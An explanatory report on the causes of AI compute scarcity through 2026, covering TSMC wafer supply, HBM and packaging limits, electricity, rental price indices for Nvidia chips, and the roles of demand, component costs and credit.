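# Export controls, electricity and concentrated chip manufacturing as causes of AI compute scarcity

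## What an AI accelerator is made of and what scarcity means

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplications and additions, huge numbers of which can run at the same time. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies use accelerators to train models and to run them for customers. The computing capacity of installed, powered accelerators is called compute. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Even so, the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

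Explanations of this scarcity tend to start with supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the processors. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Large data centers also need a great deal of electricity, which the local grid cannot always deliver. Yet output keeps growing, and TSMC expects its sales to rise 44 percent in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Why chips remain scarce as output grows depends partly on how an accelerator is assembled and partly on what "scarce" means.

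### From order to use

The supply chain begins with a designer such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. These companies own no chip factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For accelerators, the foundry is almost always TSMC. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's management said it engages with customers two to three years or more before production.

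TSMC prints the circuits onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, which is then cut into dozens of pieces called dies. Accelerator dies are made on leading-edge nodes, the most advanced manufacturing generations, which have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm. Printing their finest patterns requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. On advanced nodes, 50 to 85 percent of dies pass testing, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its dataset on chip components, and the share falls as dies get larger.

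A processor does no work while it waits for data, so each accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The amount per accelerator has grown quickly. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the 141 gigabytes on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

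The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the processor dies in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. The dies and stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A mistake at this stage is expensive because a failed package also wastes a good die and good memory.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships, and packages them about 8 weeks before. The HBM must be available before packaging starts. These timings are modelling assumptions, and they vary between Epoch AI's documents. Its FAQ gives 12 weeks for the processor, while its methodology gives 10 weeks from the finished wafer, with a range of 8 to 14. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more.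 On any of these estimates, if TSMC makes fewer wafers in spring, fewer accelerators ship in summer or early autumn.

Before a shipped accelerator can be used, manufacturers mount it in a server with ordinary processors, networking gear, cooling and power equipment. Nvidia's current systems often come as a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. Hon Hai, the Taiwanese company also known as Foxconn, assembles systems of this generation. The racks then go to a data center. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and many AI developers rent from them. OpenAI gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a further lag between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips.

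Finally, accelerators need electricity from a utility or on-site generators, and without it they sit in warehouses. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million of them need about a gigawatt, excluding cooling. The power capacity of OpenAI's fleet grew from roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI.

### The smallest input sets the total

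Each chip design needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so a buyer cannot make up for missing memory with extra processor dies, or for missing electricity with extra memory. According to a second-hand estimate relayed by the investment site Longport, a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory.

When inputs combine in fixed proportions, the scarcest one sets the total. For three inputs the rule is

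N = min(W/w, M/m, P/p)

where N is the number of accelerators that can enter use in some period. W, M and P are the available wafers, memory stacks and electrical power, and w, m and p are the amounts that one accelerator requires. More inputs simply add more terms.

The value of w comes from the factory. Epoch AI's methodology divides the number of accelerators by three things multiplied together: how many accelerators' worth of dies fit on a wafer, the share of dies that pass testing, and the share of packages that survive. If a wafer has room for 30 accelerators, 70 percent of the dies work and 95 percent of the packages succeed, the wafer yields about 20 finished accelerators. With that figure and some invented round numbers for everything else, one quarter might look like this:

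| Input | Available | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 50,000 | 1/20 of a wafer | 1,000,000 |
| Memory stacks | 6.4 million | 8 stacks | 800,000 |
| New electrical power | 900 megawatts | 1,000 watts | 900,000 |

Output is 800,000 accelerators, and memory is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the total. Another 10,000 wafers would not raise output. A quarter more memory would be enough for a million accelerators, but output would rise only to 900,000 because there is not enough power for more. Easing one shortage often raises output less than expected because another input then becomes the limit.

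A teaching calculator from Stanford applies the same idea to growth rates, setting the growth of compute equal to that of its slowest-growing input. This shortcut can mislead, because an input with slack can grow more slowly than the others for a while before it limits output. In the example above, suppose wafers grow by 45 percent a year, memory by 28 percent and power by 15 percent, which are three of the calculator's default values. After one year there is enough memory for 1.02 million accelerators and enough power for 1.04 million, so memory is still the limit. Power becomes the limit only in the second year.

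Stocks can cover a shortage for a few months, so the rule may not apply immediately. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up much of the raw materials in it. New designs also change how much of each input a chip needs. If each chip uses twice as much memory, the same memory supply is enough for only half as many chips, though each may do more work. The rule also applies to each company separately, so one buyer may have chips but no power while another has power but no chips.

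### High prices, shortages and rationing

In this report, a good is scarce when its supply cannot expand quickly to meet what buyers want at a price near the cost of production. Some buyers then go without, either because the price rises above what they will pay or because sellers choose to supply others. This is narrower than the broadest economic sense, in which nearly everything is scarce because people would take more of it if it were free.

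Suppose a foundry can make 100,000 wafers a quarter. Customers would order 150,000 at $20,000 each, which is Epoch AI's median estimate for TSMC's 3 nm wafers, and 100,000 at $30,000. If the foundry charges $30,000, the market clears, so wafers are expensive but anyone willing to pay that price can buy them. If it charges $20,000, there is a shortage of 50,000 wafers in the strict sense, and the foundry has to ration them by choosing whose orders to fill.

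The numbers of wafers and accelerators are the same at either price, but the price affects who gets them and who keeps the money. At the lower price, the foundry forgoes $1 billion a quarter, which customers with an allocation can capture by selling or renting out what they make at prices that reflect the scarcity. A modest wafer price is therefore a poor measure of how scarce compute is. Prices further down the chain, such as the hourly rent of an accelerator, may be a better one.

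Actual markets use both price and rationing. Memory has leaned towards price: some conventional memory chips rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The wafer market looks more like rationing. TSMC's management described its pricing on the January 2026 call as "strategic, not opportunistic". A company's account of its own pricing is weak evidence, but CNAS also cites reports that Nvidia and Broadcom asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. They would presumably have paid more if that had been enough to secure it. CNAS calls additional capacity locked up by long-term contracts "unavailable at any price". That is a little too strong, since a contract holder might sell its place for enough money, but it describes a newcomer's position fairly well.

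### How supply can grow fast and stay tight

Accelerators can be scarce even while supply is growing, if demand grows faster. The total computing power of accelerators sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Suppose supply and demand both start at 100, and each year demand at the current price grows fourfold while supply grows 2.5-fold. After one year, supply is 250 and demand is 400. After two years, supply is 625 and demand is 1,600. Supply has grown more than sixfold, but it covers only 39 percent of what buyers want. Either the price rises until most of that demand goes away, or sellers turn most of it down.

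The fourfold figure is in line with recent growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing about fourfold a year. But these figures measure only what the two companies bought, not how much more they would have bought if they could. Part of their growth also came out of other users' share of the total, so fourfold should not be taken as the growth rate of demand everywhere. Prices, waiting times and refused orders are better evidence of unmet demand.

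### Short-run and long-run supply

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. If a 50 percent rise in wafer prices raised output by 5 percent, the elasticity would be 0.1, and supply would be very inelastic.

In the short run, a manufacturer can increase output only by getting more from the factories it has already built. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, described converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, raising output per factory and shifting capacity between nodes. These measures can add only a limited amount. CNAS puts the use of TSMC's 3 nm capacity at around 70 percent in early 2025 and near or even above 100 percent since late that year, partly because the company delayed maintenance. At that level, a plant mostly cannot respond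 to a price rise by producing more the next quarter, as it could at 70 percent.

In the long run, manufacturers can add capacity. A new chip factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. TSMC can be quicker where it is already building. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张's Chinese-language transcript in *台积电法说会*. A new generation of technology takes much longer, and Wei said that developing one, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years.

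Supply to AI companies can be fairly elastic even when total supply is fixed, because they can outbid other buyers, but it stops being elastic as their share grows. If AI companies use a tenth of all advanced wafers, they can double their share without a new factory by outbidding phone makers and others for a ninth of the rest. Once they use nine tenths of an input, they have almost no one left to outbid. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 AI's share was close to a tenth for advanced wafers and close to nine tenths for HBM and packaging.

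Scarcity is persistent when it outlasts the time needed to build new capacity. If factories take three years to build, an 18-month shortage is unsurprising, but a five-year shortage needs further explanation. Demand may have kept growing faster than each round of building could meet, suppliers may have chosen to build too little, or a different input may have become the limit.

Whether the scarcity of compute counts as persistent depends partly on the starting date. Epoch AI describes wafers, HBM and packaging as all in tight supply since 2023, which by late 2026 is longer than the low end of CNAS's range for building a new factory. But by CNAS's figures, TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, so much of the capacity that might have ended the scarcity got a late start. It seems better to count from when the shortage became visible, because slow decisions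 to build are one possible cause of persistence and the test should not exclude them. Counted that way, the scarcity is at least close to persistent, and the expected date of relief has moved later. In April 2026 Wei did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. By October TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

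## Signs of scarcity: rental prices, waiting times and rationing

Rental prices are the most detailed public evidence of how scarce compute is. Sellers quote them per GPU-hour, meaning one accelerator rented for one hour. Much of the data comes from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out accelerators. Most of it covers a few Nvidia chips: the H100, released in 2022; the H200, which has the same processor with more memory; and the newer B200 and B300, from the Blackwell generation.

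### From the 2023 shortage to the 2026 rise

The longest series covers the H100. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report for one-year contracts. It also tracks on-demand prices, which customers pay when they rent without a commitment, and a composite index that blends several kinds of price. These are some of the figures from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per GPU-hour:

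| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

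The midpoint for one-year contracts fell by 43 percent between late 2023 and October 2025. As prices fell, SemiAnalysis described a "buyers' market" in which many cloud providers competed for mostly the same customers. It also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Scarcity since 2023 has therefore been uneven. Wafers, memory and packaging may have been tight throughout, as Epoch AI describes them, but for much of 2024 and 2025 someone who wanted to rent an H100 could find one at a falling price.

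One-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). That was still well below the 2023 level, but prices kept rising over the summer. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn, a platform for trading compute, put the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month, the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75.

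By 23 November, Ornn put the rental price of the H200 at $6.53 and that of the B200 at $9.07. The H200 had fallen 16 percent and the B200 about 9 percent from peaks earlier that month, and the B300 had fallen 24 percent from its mid-October peak. The B200 still cost 48 percent more than in late August. These figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), which carried a report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe.

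### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). The index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals, which probably get discounts. The advertised median is based on 36 on-demand list prices from 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those prices. List prices can be far above what customers typically pay. Nebius raised its H100 price from $2.95 in May to $4.50 in October, but the new rates apply to a fairly small share of its business, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

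Neither figure covers most of the world's compute. Four of the five companies that own most of it are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which use many of their accelerators for their own products or rent them out on long private contracts. Neoclouds and AI developers also negotiate their biggest deals privately and rarely publish the prices. These contracts typically run for four or five years and cover 50 or 100 megawatts each, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

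Most rental indices therefore reflect what buyers without long contracts pay for additional chips. These prices are useful for detecting scarcity, but they can exaggerate what the average user pays. Until November, SpaceX, which rents out accelerators in its data centers, charged $15 to $15.50 for Blackwell chips in small clusters. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid around $10 to $12.

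Some measures also react late. SemiAnalysis's composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose by 38 percent and on-demand chips sold out. The composite gives the most weight to hyperscalers, and on-demand sellers tend to hold a price steady for months and then change it abruptly. When demand surges, the number of chips they have rented out rises before their prices do. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned guide to a rival index, reports that the B200 price rose by 24 percent in March 2026 while the H100 price barely moved. But SemiAnalysis's midpoint for one-year H100 contracts rose by about 13 percent that month.

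In late November EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" B200 price of $9.52. The article does not name the index or explain how the price was calculated. But the price is close to Ornn's figure of $9.07 from five days earlier, so it probably also reflects open-market deals and leaves out long contracts.

A change in the mix of chips can also look like a price rise. In AIMultiple's *GPU index*, the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But each median uses whatever providers list that month, and some chips in the group, including the B300, were not yet on the market in 2024. The median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. That group also contains many slower and cheaper chips, so its median is a poor guide to the price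 of the H100 alone.

### Why the rent of an old chip matters

A new chip may rent for a high price because it is scarce, because it does more work per hour, or because it costs more to build. The last two reasons can't explain a rise in the rent of an H100 that has been running since 2023, because its speed has not changed and its owner has already paid for it. Its rent would normally fall as newer chips do much of the same work for less, and it did fall until late 2025. When it rises instead, the most likely reason is that customers who would prefer newer chips cannot get enough of them. 정 explains the jump in September the same way.

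Other prices for old chips show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases for another four years. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of its price series reported that vendors of whole servers were asking 76 percent of the new price for refurbished H100 systems, though buyers may pay less.

H100 rental prices are an imperfect sign of scarcity. Better software can make an old chip more useful, and H100s still offer good value for some training work. AI developers have also been renewing their H100 leases, so relatively few chips return to the open market, and a small number of deals may set the price.

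The H100's rental price also showed little of the autumn rise. It was $2.95 on 28 November, down from $3.28 in early September, if the two readings come from comparable indices. Over the same period, the H200's price rose by about half, to $6.88. Since the two chips share a processor, customers seem to have been paying the H200's higher price mainly for its extra memory. This evidence suggests that compute of every kind was scarce in the first half of 2026, but that by November the scarcity was more concentrated in newer chips and those with more memory.

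### Sold-out capacity, waiting times and usage limits

Prices understate a shortage when sellers have nothing left to rent. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a small order by industry standards, and half of the providers it asked had sold out. Customers who already had on-demand machines kept them despite price rises, and some sublet part of their clusters. Some bought short-term B200 capacity from Amazon at $14 an hour.

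The wait for a new Blackwell cluster stretched from March into June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Neoclouds could choose among customers, so they also rationed through terms other than price. They asked for longer contracts and larger prepayments, picked start dates that suited them, and in some cases stopped renting out single servers.

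SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it could benefit from a sense of urgency. So could Nebius, whose management indicated in September that it could immediately sell all of its 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts. But customers' willingness to sign four-year renewals for old chips is harder to dismiss as marketing.

AI companies also ration their customers' use. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand was overwhelming its GPUs. That August Anthropic added weekly limits to its paid Claude subscriptions. OpenAI's limit is stronger evidence of scarcity because it was sudden and temporary. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing for extra use, so Anthropic would need some cap even if it had chips to spare, and it also wanted to stop people sharing and reselling accounts.

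Scarcity appeared to ease in late November 2026. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to between $10 and $12, about what its large customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price at the time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SemiAnalysis told clients it was seeing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown".

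Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that only deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk is not a neutral observer, but his claim is consistent with SpaceX's price cut, which applied to small clusters. The scarcity premium for small customers had shrunk, though rents were still far above summer levels.

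### Demand, costs or credit

The most common explanation for the rise is demand from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, which takes much more compute than a short chat. This explanation fits the timing of events in early 2026 well. Most of the remaining spare rental capacity disappeared in January and February. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about a quarter later, and coding agents accounted for a large part of that growth. SemiAnalysis also points to demand from image and video generation.

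Demand explains rental prices less well in the autumn. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what tens of thousands of US businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. According to SpaceX资讯, that spending jumped 42 percent in July but grew only 1.5 percent over August and September combined, and 1.65 percent in October. Yet B200 rents kept climbing until early November.

Spending may be the wrong measure of demand, because the price of a token, the unit of text AI companies bill by, was falling. In the week to 15 November the businesses used 27 percent more tokens than a month earlier but spent only 12 percent more. Ramp's data also leave out consumers and the compute used for training, and AI developers rent chips based on the sales they expect. The slowdown therefore weakens the demand explanation for the autumn but does not rule it out.

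Higher component costs could also explain the rise in rental prices. Memory prices soared in early 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Hashrate Index put a new B300 system at about $68,000 per GPU, which is $1.94 an hour over four years of continuous use, before power, buildings and interest. If the server had cost 50% more, the owner would have needed to charge about another dollar an hour. Nebius raised its list price for a B300 by $3.40 an hour between May and October, so even a 50% increase in server prices would directly explain less than a third of the rise.

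High server costs can also raise rents indirectly. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because servers were expensive, which left fewer chips to rent. This could raise the rent of every chip, including those bought years ago. The indirect effect probably mattered more than the direct one, but nobody has published a count of the delayed or abandoned clusters.

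The third candidate is credit. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy accelerators, often with the chips as collateral, and this became harder in autumn 2026. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that global debt issuance for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, though a few large deals can swing monthly totals. Banks and investors valued the chips at less than Nvidia did, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). A rise in US interest rates also made borrowing harder, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*. By late November, CoreWeave's bonds were at record lows, and server maker HPE's finance arm was refusing credit to specialised AI cloud startups.

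Some reports in November also said that lenders had cut the share of a chip's cost that they would finance. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* that one CoreWeave loan of $2.6 billion covers 70 percent of the cost of the GPUs, while SpaceX first puts in 15 percent from its own cash on a lease of up to $51.3 billion. Lenders evidently offer better terms to stronger borrowers. But these deals show terms at only one moment, and confirming a cut would require comparing similar loans over time.

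Tighter credit could raise or lower chip rents. A neocloud that cannot borrow buys fewer chips, so fewer reach the open rental market. A hyperscaler with cash may buy them instead, which keeps total compute the same but leaves fewer chips for small renters. But an indebted owner that needs income quickly may cut its prices. Falling rents can also tighten credit, because they reduce a chip's value as collateral.

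The timing counts against credit as the main cause of the 2026 rise. Rents rose in January and February, months before debt issuance dropped, and they fell in November, when borrowing was hard. Credit could matter more in 2027 if neoclouds cancel planned clusters. Nvidia has offset some of the pressure by backing these companies with more than $170 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

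Rental prices alone cannot show whether demand has grown or supply has shrunk, because either would raise them. A fall in supply alone would also have reduced chip shipments, but in June JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026. Since rents and shipments both went up, demand must have grown by more than the new supply could meet.

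Rental prices, even combined with data on quantities, are not enough to identify what kept supply from growing faster. A chip that TSMC never made for lack of wafers, one waiting for memory, and one sitting in a warehouse without power all have the same effect on the market, because customers cannot rent any of them.

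## Processor wafers and the dependence on TSMC

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers. Analysts who give that figure may also be counting the older 7 nm generation, so Epoch AI models TSMC's share of capacity at 5 nm and below as a range from 85 to 95 percent. Its median estimates imply that in 2025 TSMC produced about 3.4 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm, while other companies, chiefly Samsung and Intel, produced about 380,000.

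That remainder is about as many wafers as went into all Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators that year, so the rest of the industry's volume is not negligible. Accelerator production stays at TSMC mainly because large dies are hard to make well and a finished design is hard to move to another manufacturer.

### How a leading-edge wafer is made

A foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, and builds the circuit on it in layers, first the transistors and then the wiring that connects them. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and shines light through a mask that carries the pattern. It then develops the coating, etches away the film that the coating no longer protects, and cleans or polishes the surface for the next layer. A leading-edge wafer goes through dozens of these rounds, with more than a thousand steps in total,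 over roughly three months.

The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The previous generation of machines uses 193 nm light and needs several exposures to print lines that EUV can print in one. Foundries still use the older machines for coarser layers.

A stray particle or a misaligned layer can ruin the die it falls on, and a larger die is more likely to be hit. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is

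Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.045 defects per square centimetre, 96 percent of phone processors of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 70 percent of accelerator dies of 8 square centimetres. If the defect rate doubled, the phone chip's yield would fall to 91 percent and the accelerator's to 49 percent. Designers soften this effect by including spare circuits, so that they can still sell a die with a few faults. Even so, a factory that is good enough for phone chips may be a poor place to make accelerators.

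### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that fit on a wafer depends on the size of the die. A die of 25 by 32 mm has an area of 800 square millimetres, which is near the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure and close to the 814 square millimetres of the H100's die.

Epoch AI treats the outer 3 mm of the wafer as unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm across. Its area is equal to about 85 dies, but rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation subtracts the dies lost at the edge:

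dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A) = 85 − 23 = 62

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of the die. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators each contain two large dies, so 62 dies are enough for at most 31 accelerators. At the yields used earlier, 70 percent for dies and 95 percent for packages, they produce about 20 finished accelerators.

The die yield is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 85 percent, or between 15 and 25 accelerators per wafer. Raising the yield from 50 to 70 percent produces 40 percent more accelerators from the same number of wafers, so improving yields on a new process can add as much output as a new factory.

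If each of these accelerators draws 1,000 watts, a gigawatt of them would take about 49,000 wafers. That is close to the estimate for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which was 55,000 wafers per gigawatt at 3 nm. The match is partly coincidence, because a Rubin chip draws much more than 1,000 watts and the estimate may also count other processors in the rack.

### Why a design cannot move quickly to Samsung or Intel

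Engineers design a chip for one manufacturing process. The foundry gives them rules for the shapes and spacings it can print, models of how its transistors behave, and libraries of ready-made blocks such as logic gates, small memories and the interfaces to HBM. Another foundry has different rules, and its blocks differ in size, speed and power use. The transistors can also differ in shape. In Samsung's 2 nm process, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides, while in TSMC's 3 nm process it covers three sides of a thin fin.

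A company that switches foundries can keep its description of what the chip computes, but it has to redo the physical layout, replace or license many blocks, and check timing and heat again. It then pays for a new set of masks and waits months for the first wafers. If those have faults, it corrects the design and waits again. The chip then goes through reliability tests, trial packaging with HBM, and tests by the customers who will use it. TSMC's customers start working with the foundry two to three years before production. A designer that chose Samsung in late 2026 would probably not get large volumes before late 2028.

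Yield is a further obstacle. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, puts the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process at 60 percent and describes the company as a backup where AI designers might place small orders. He does not give the die size, which strongly affects yield. If the figure refers to a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the simple formula above implies that under 2 percent of accelerator dies would be free of defects. Spare circuits would raise the usable share, perhaps by a lot, but a 60 percent yield on a small chip would still suggest a poor yield on a large one.

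Money alone does not raise yields quickly. According to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), reaching high yields takes 12 to 18 months of engineering work after a factory starts operating, and much of TSMC's knowledge resides in its engineering teams and is hard to transfer. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called a South Korean competitor's goal of catching up within ten years a "pipe dream" and said the competitor had set the same goal 20 years ago.

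Wei is not neutral, but other companies' choices support his view. Although Intel has advanced factories of its own, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that TSMC would continue to make some of Intel's advanced chips, the Taipei Times reported. TSMC has also discussed using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build. Wei said on the October earnings call that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the plant, according to 张's transcript.

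A chip designer can still add a second supplier over several years by planning two versions of a chip from the start, though this means doing much of the work twice. It does little to help a company that is short of wafers next quarter.

### A tenth of the wafers in 2025

Until recently, AI accelerators used a small share of leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI's methodology estimates that accelerators from the four largest US designers used about 7 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis gives about 12 percent for 2025. Both 2025 estimates imply roughly 400,000 wafers. The percentages differ mostly because the second analysis assumes a longer gap between making the dies and shipping the accelerator, so it compares the same chips with an earlier year's wafer supply, which was smaller.

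Nvidia alone accounted for 7.4 percent in 2025. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. These shares leave out the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centers, so AI's full share was higher. Most leading-edge wafers still went into phones, PCs and other products.

This made wafers a less strict limit than memory or packaging, because AI buyers could take capacity from others. They could also afford to pay more for it, since processor dies made up only 13 to 14 percent of what the designers spent on components, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. At $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, the accelerator in the worked example contains about $900 of processor silicon. Doubling the wafer price would add about $900, or a little over 1 percent, to the roughly $68,000 per GPU that buyers pay for a complete B300 system.

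A phone maker is less able to absorb a higher wafer price. A $20,000 wafer holds nearly 600 working phone processors of 1 square centimetre, at about $34 each. Doubling the wafer price would add 8 or 9 percent to the cost of a $400 phone, and some customers would keep their old phones.

TSMC does not auction its wafers, so "outbidding" has mostly meant committing earlier and to larger orders. 2ooks' *Dylan Patel* (2026), a set of notes on an interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, says Nvidia secured its allocation early while Google was slow to react. Kandek (2026), writing about the same interview, adds that some of the capacity for AI chips came from phone chips. In June 2026, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that he would refrain from raising prices, as Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*. A week later, Sohail wrote that TSMC would have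 to charge 15 percent more for 3 nm wafers.

### The move to 3 nm in 2026

In 2025 most accelerators were made on the 5 nm family of processes, which includes the 4 nm process used for Nvidia's B200 and B300. AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU already used 3 nm. Nvidia's Rubin generation, which has by far the largest volumes, follows them to 3 nm.

The move to 3 nm left AI buyers competing for fewer wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 1.4 million wafers at 3 nm in 2025, compared with 2.4 million at 5 nm, and Apple was already a very large 3 nm customer. Ten gigawatts of Rubin chips would need 550,000 wafers at 3 nm, more than the four designers used at 3 nm and 5 nm combined in 2025. Sohail, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity had reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026. At that rate, ten gigawatts would take more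 than a quarter of a year's output, and twenty would take more than half.

That leaves fewer wafers for AI buyers to take from others, and some of the competing orders also come from AI. On the October call, Wei said AI agents were raising demand for ordinary processors and that demand for networking chips was also growing. Data centers need both, so diverting wafers from these chips to accelerators would shift the shortage to processors and networking chips.

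TSMC has increased 3 nm output quickly. The node accounted for 28 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while total revenue rose from about $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm sales grew from $8 billion to about $13 billion. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 per wafer, the later figure would equal nearly 220,000 wafers a month, well above the capacity reported in June. TSMC most likely got more wafers out of its factories and also earned more on each.

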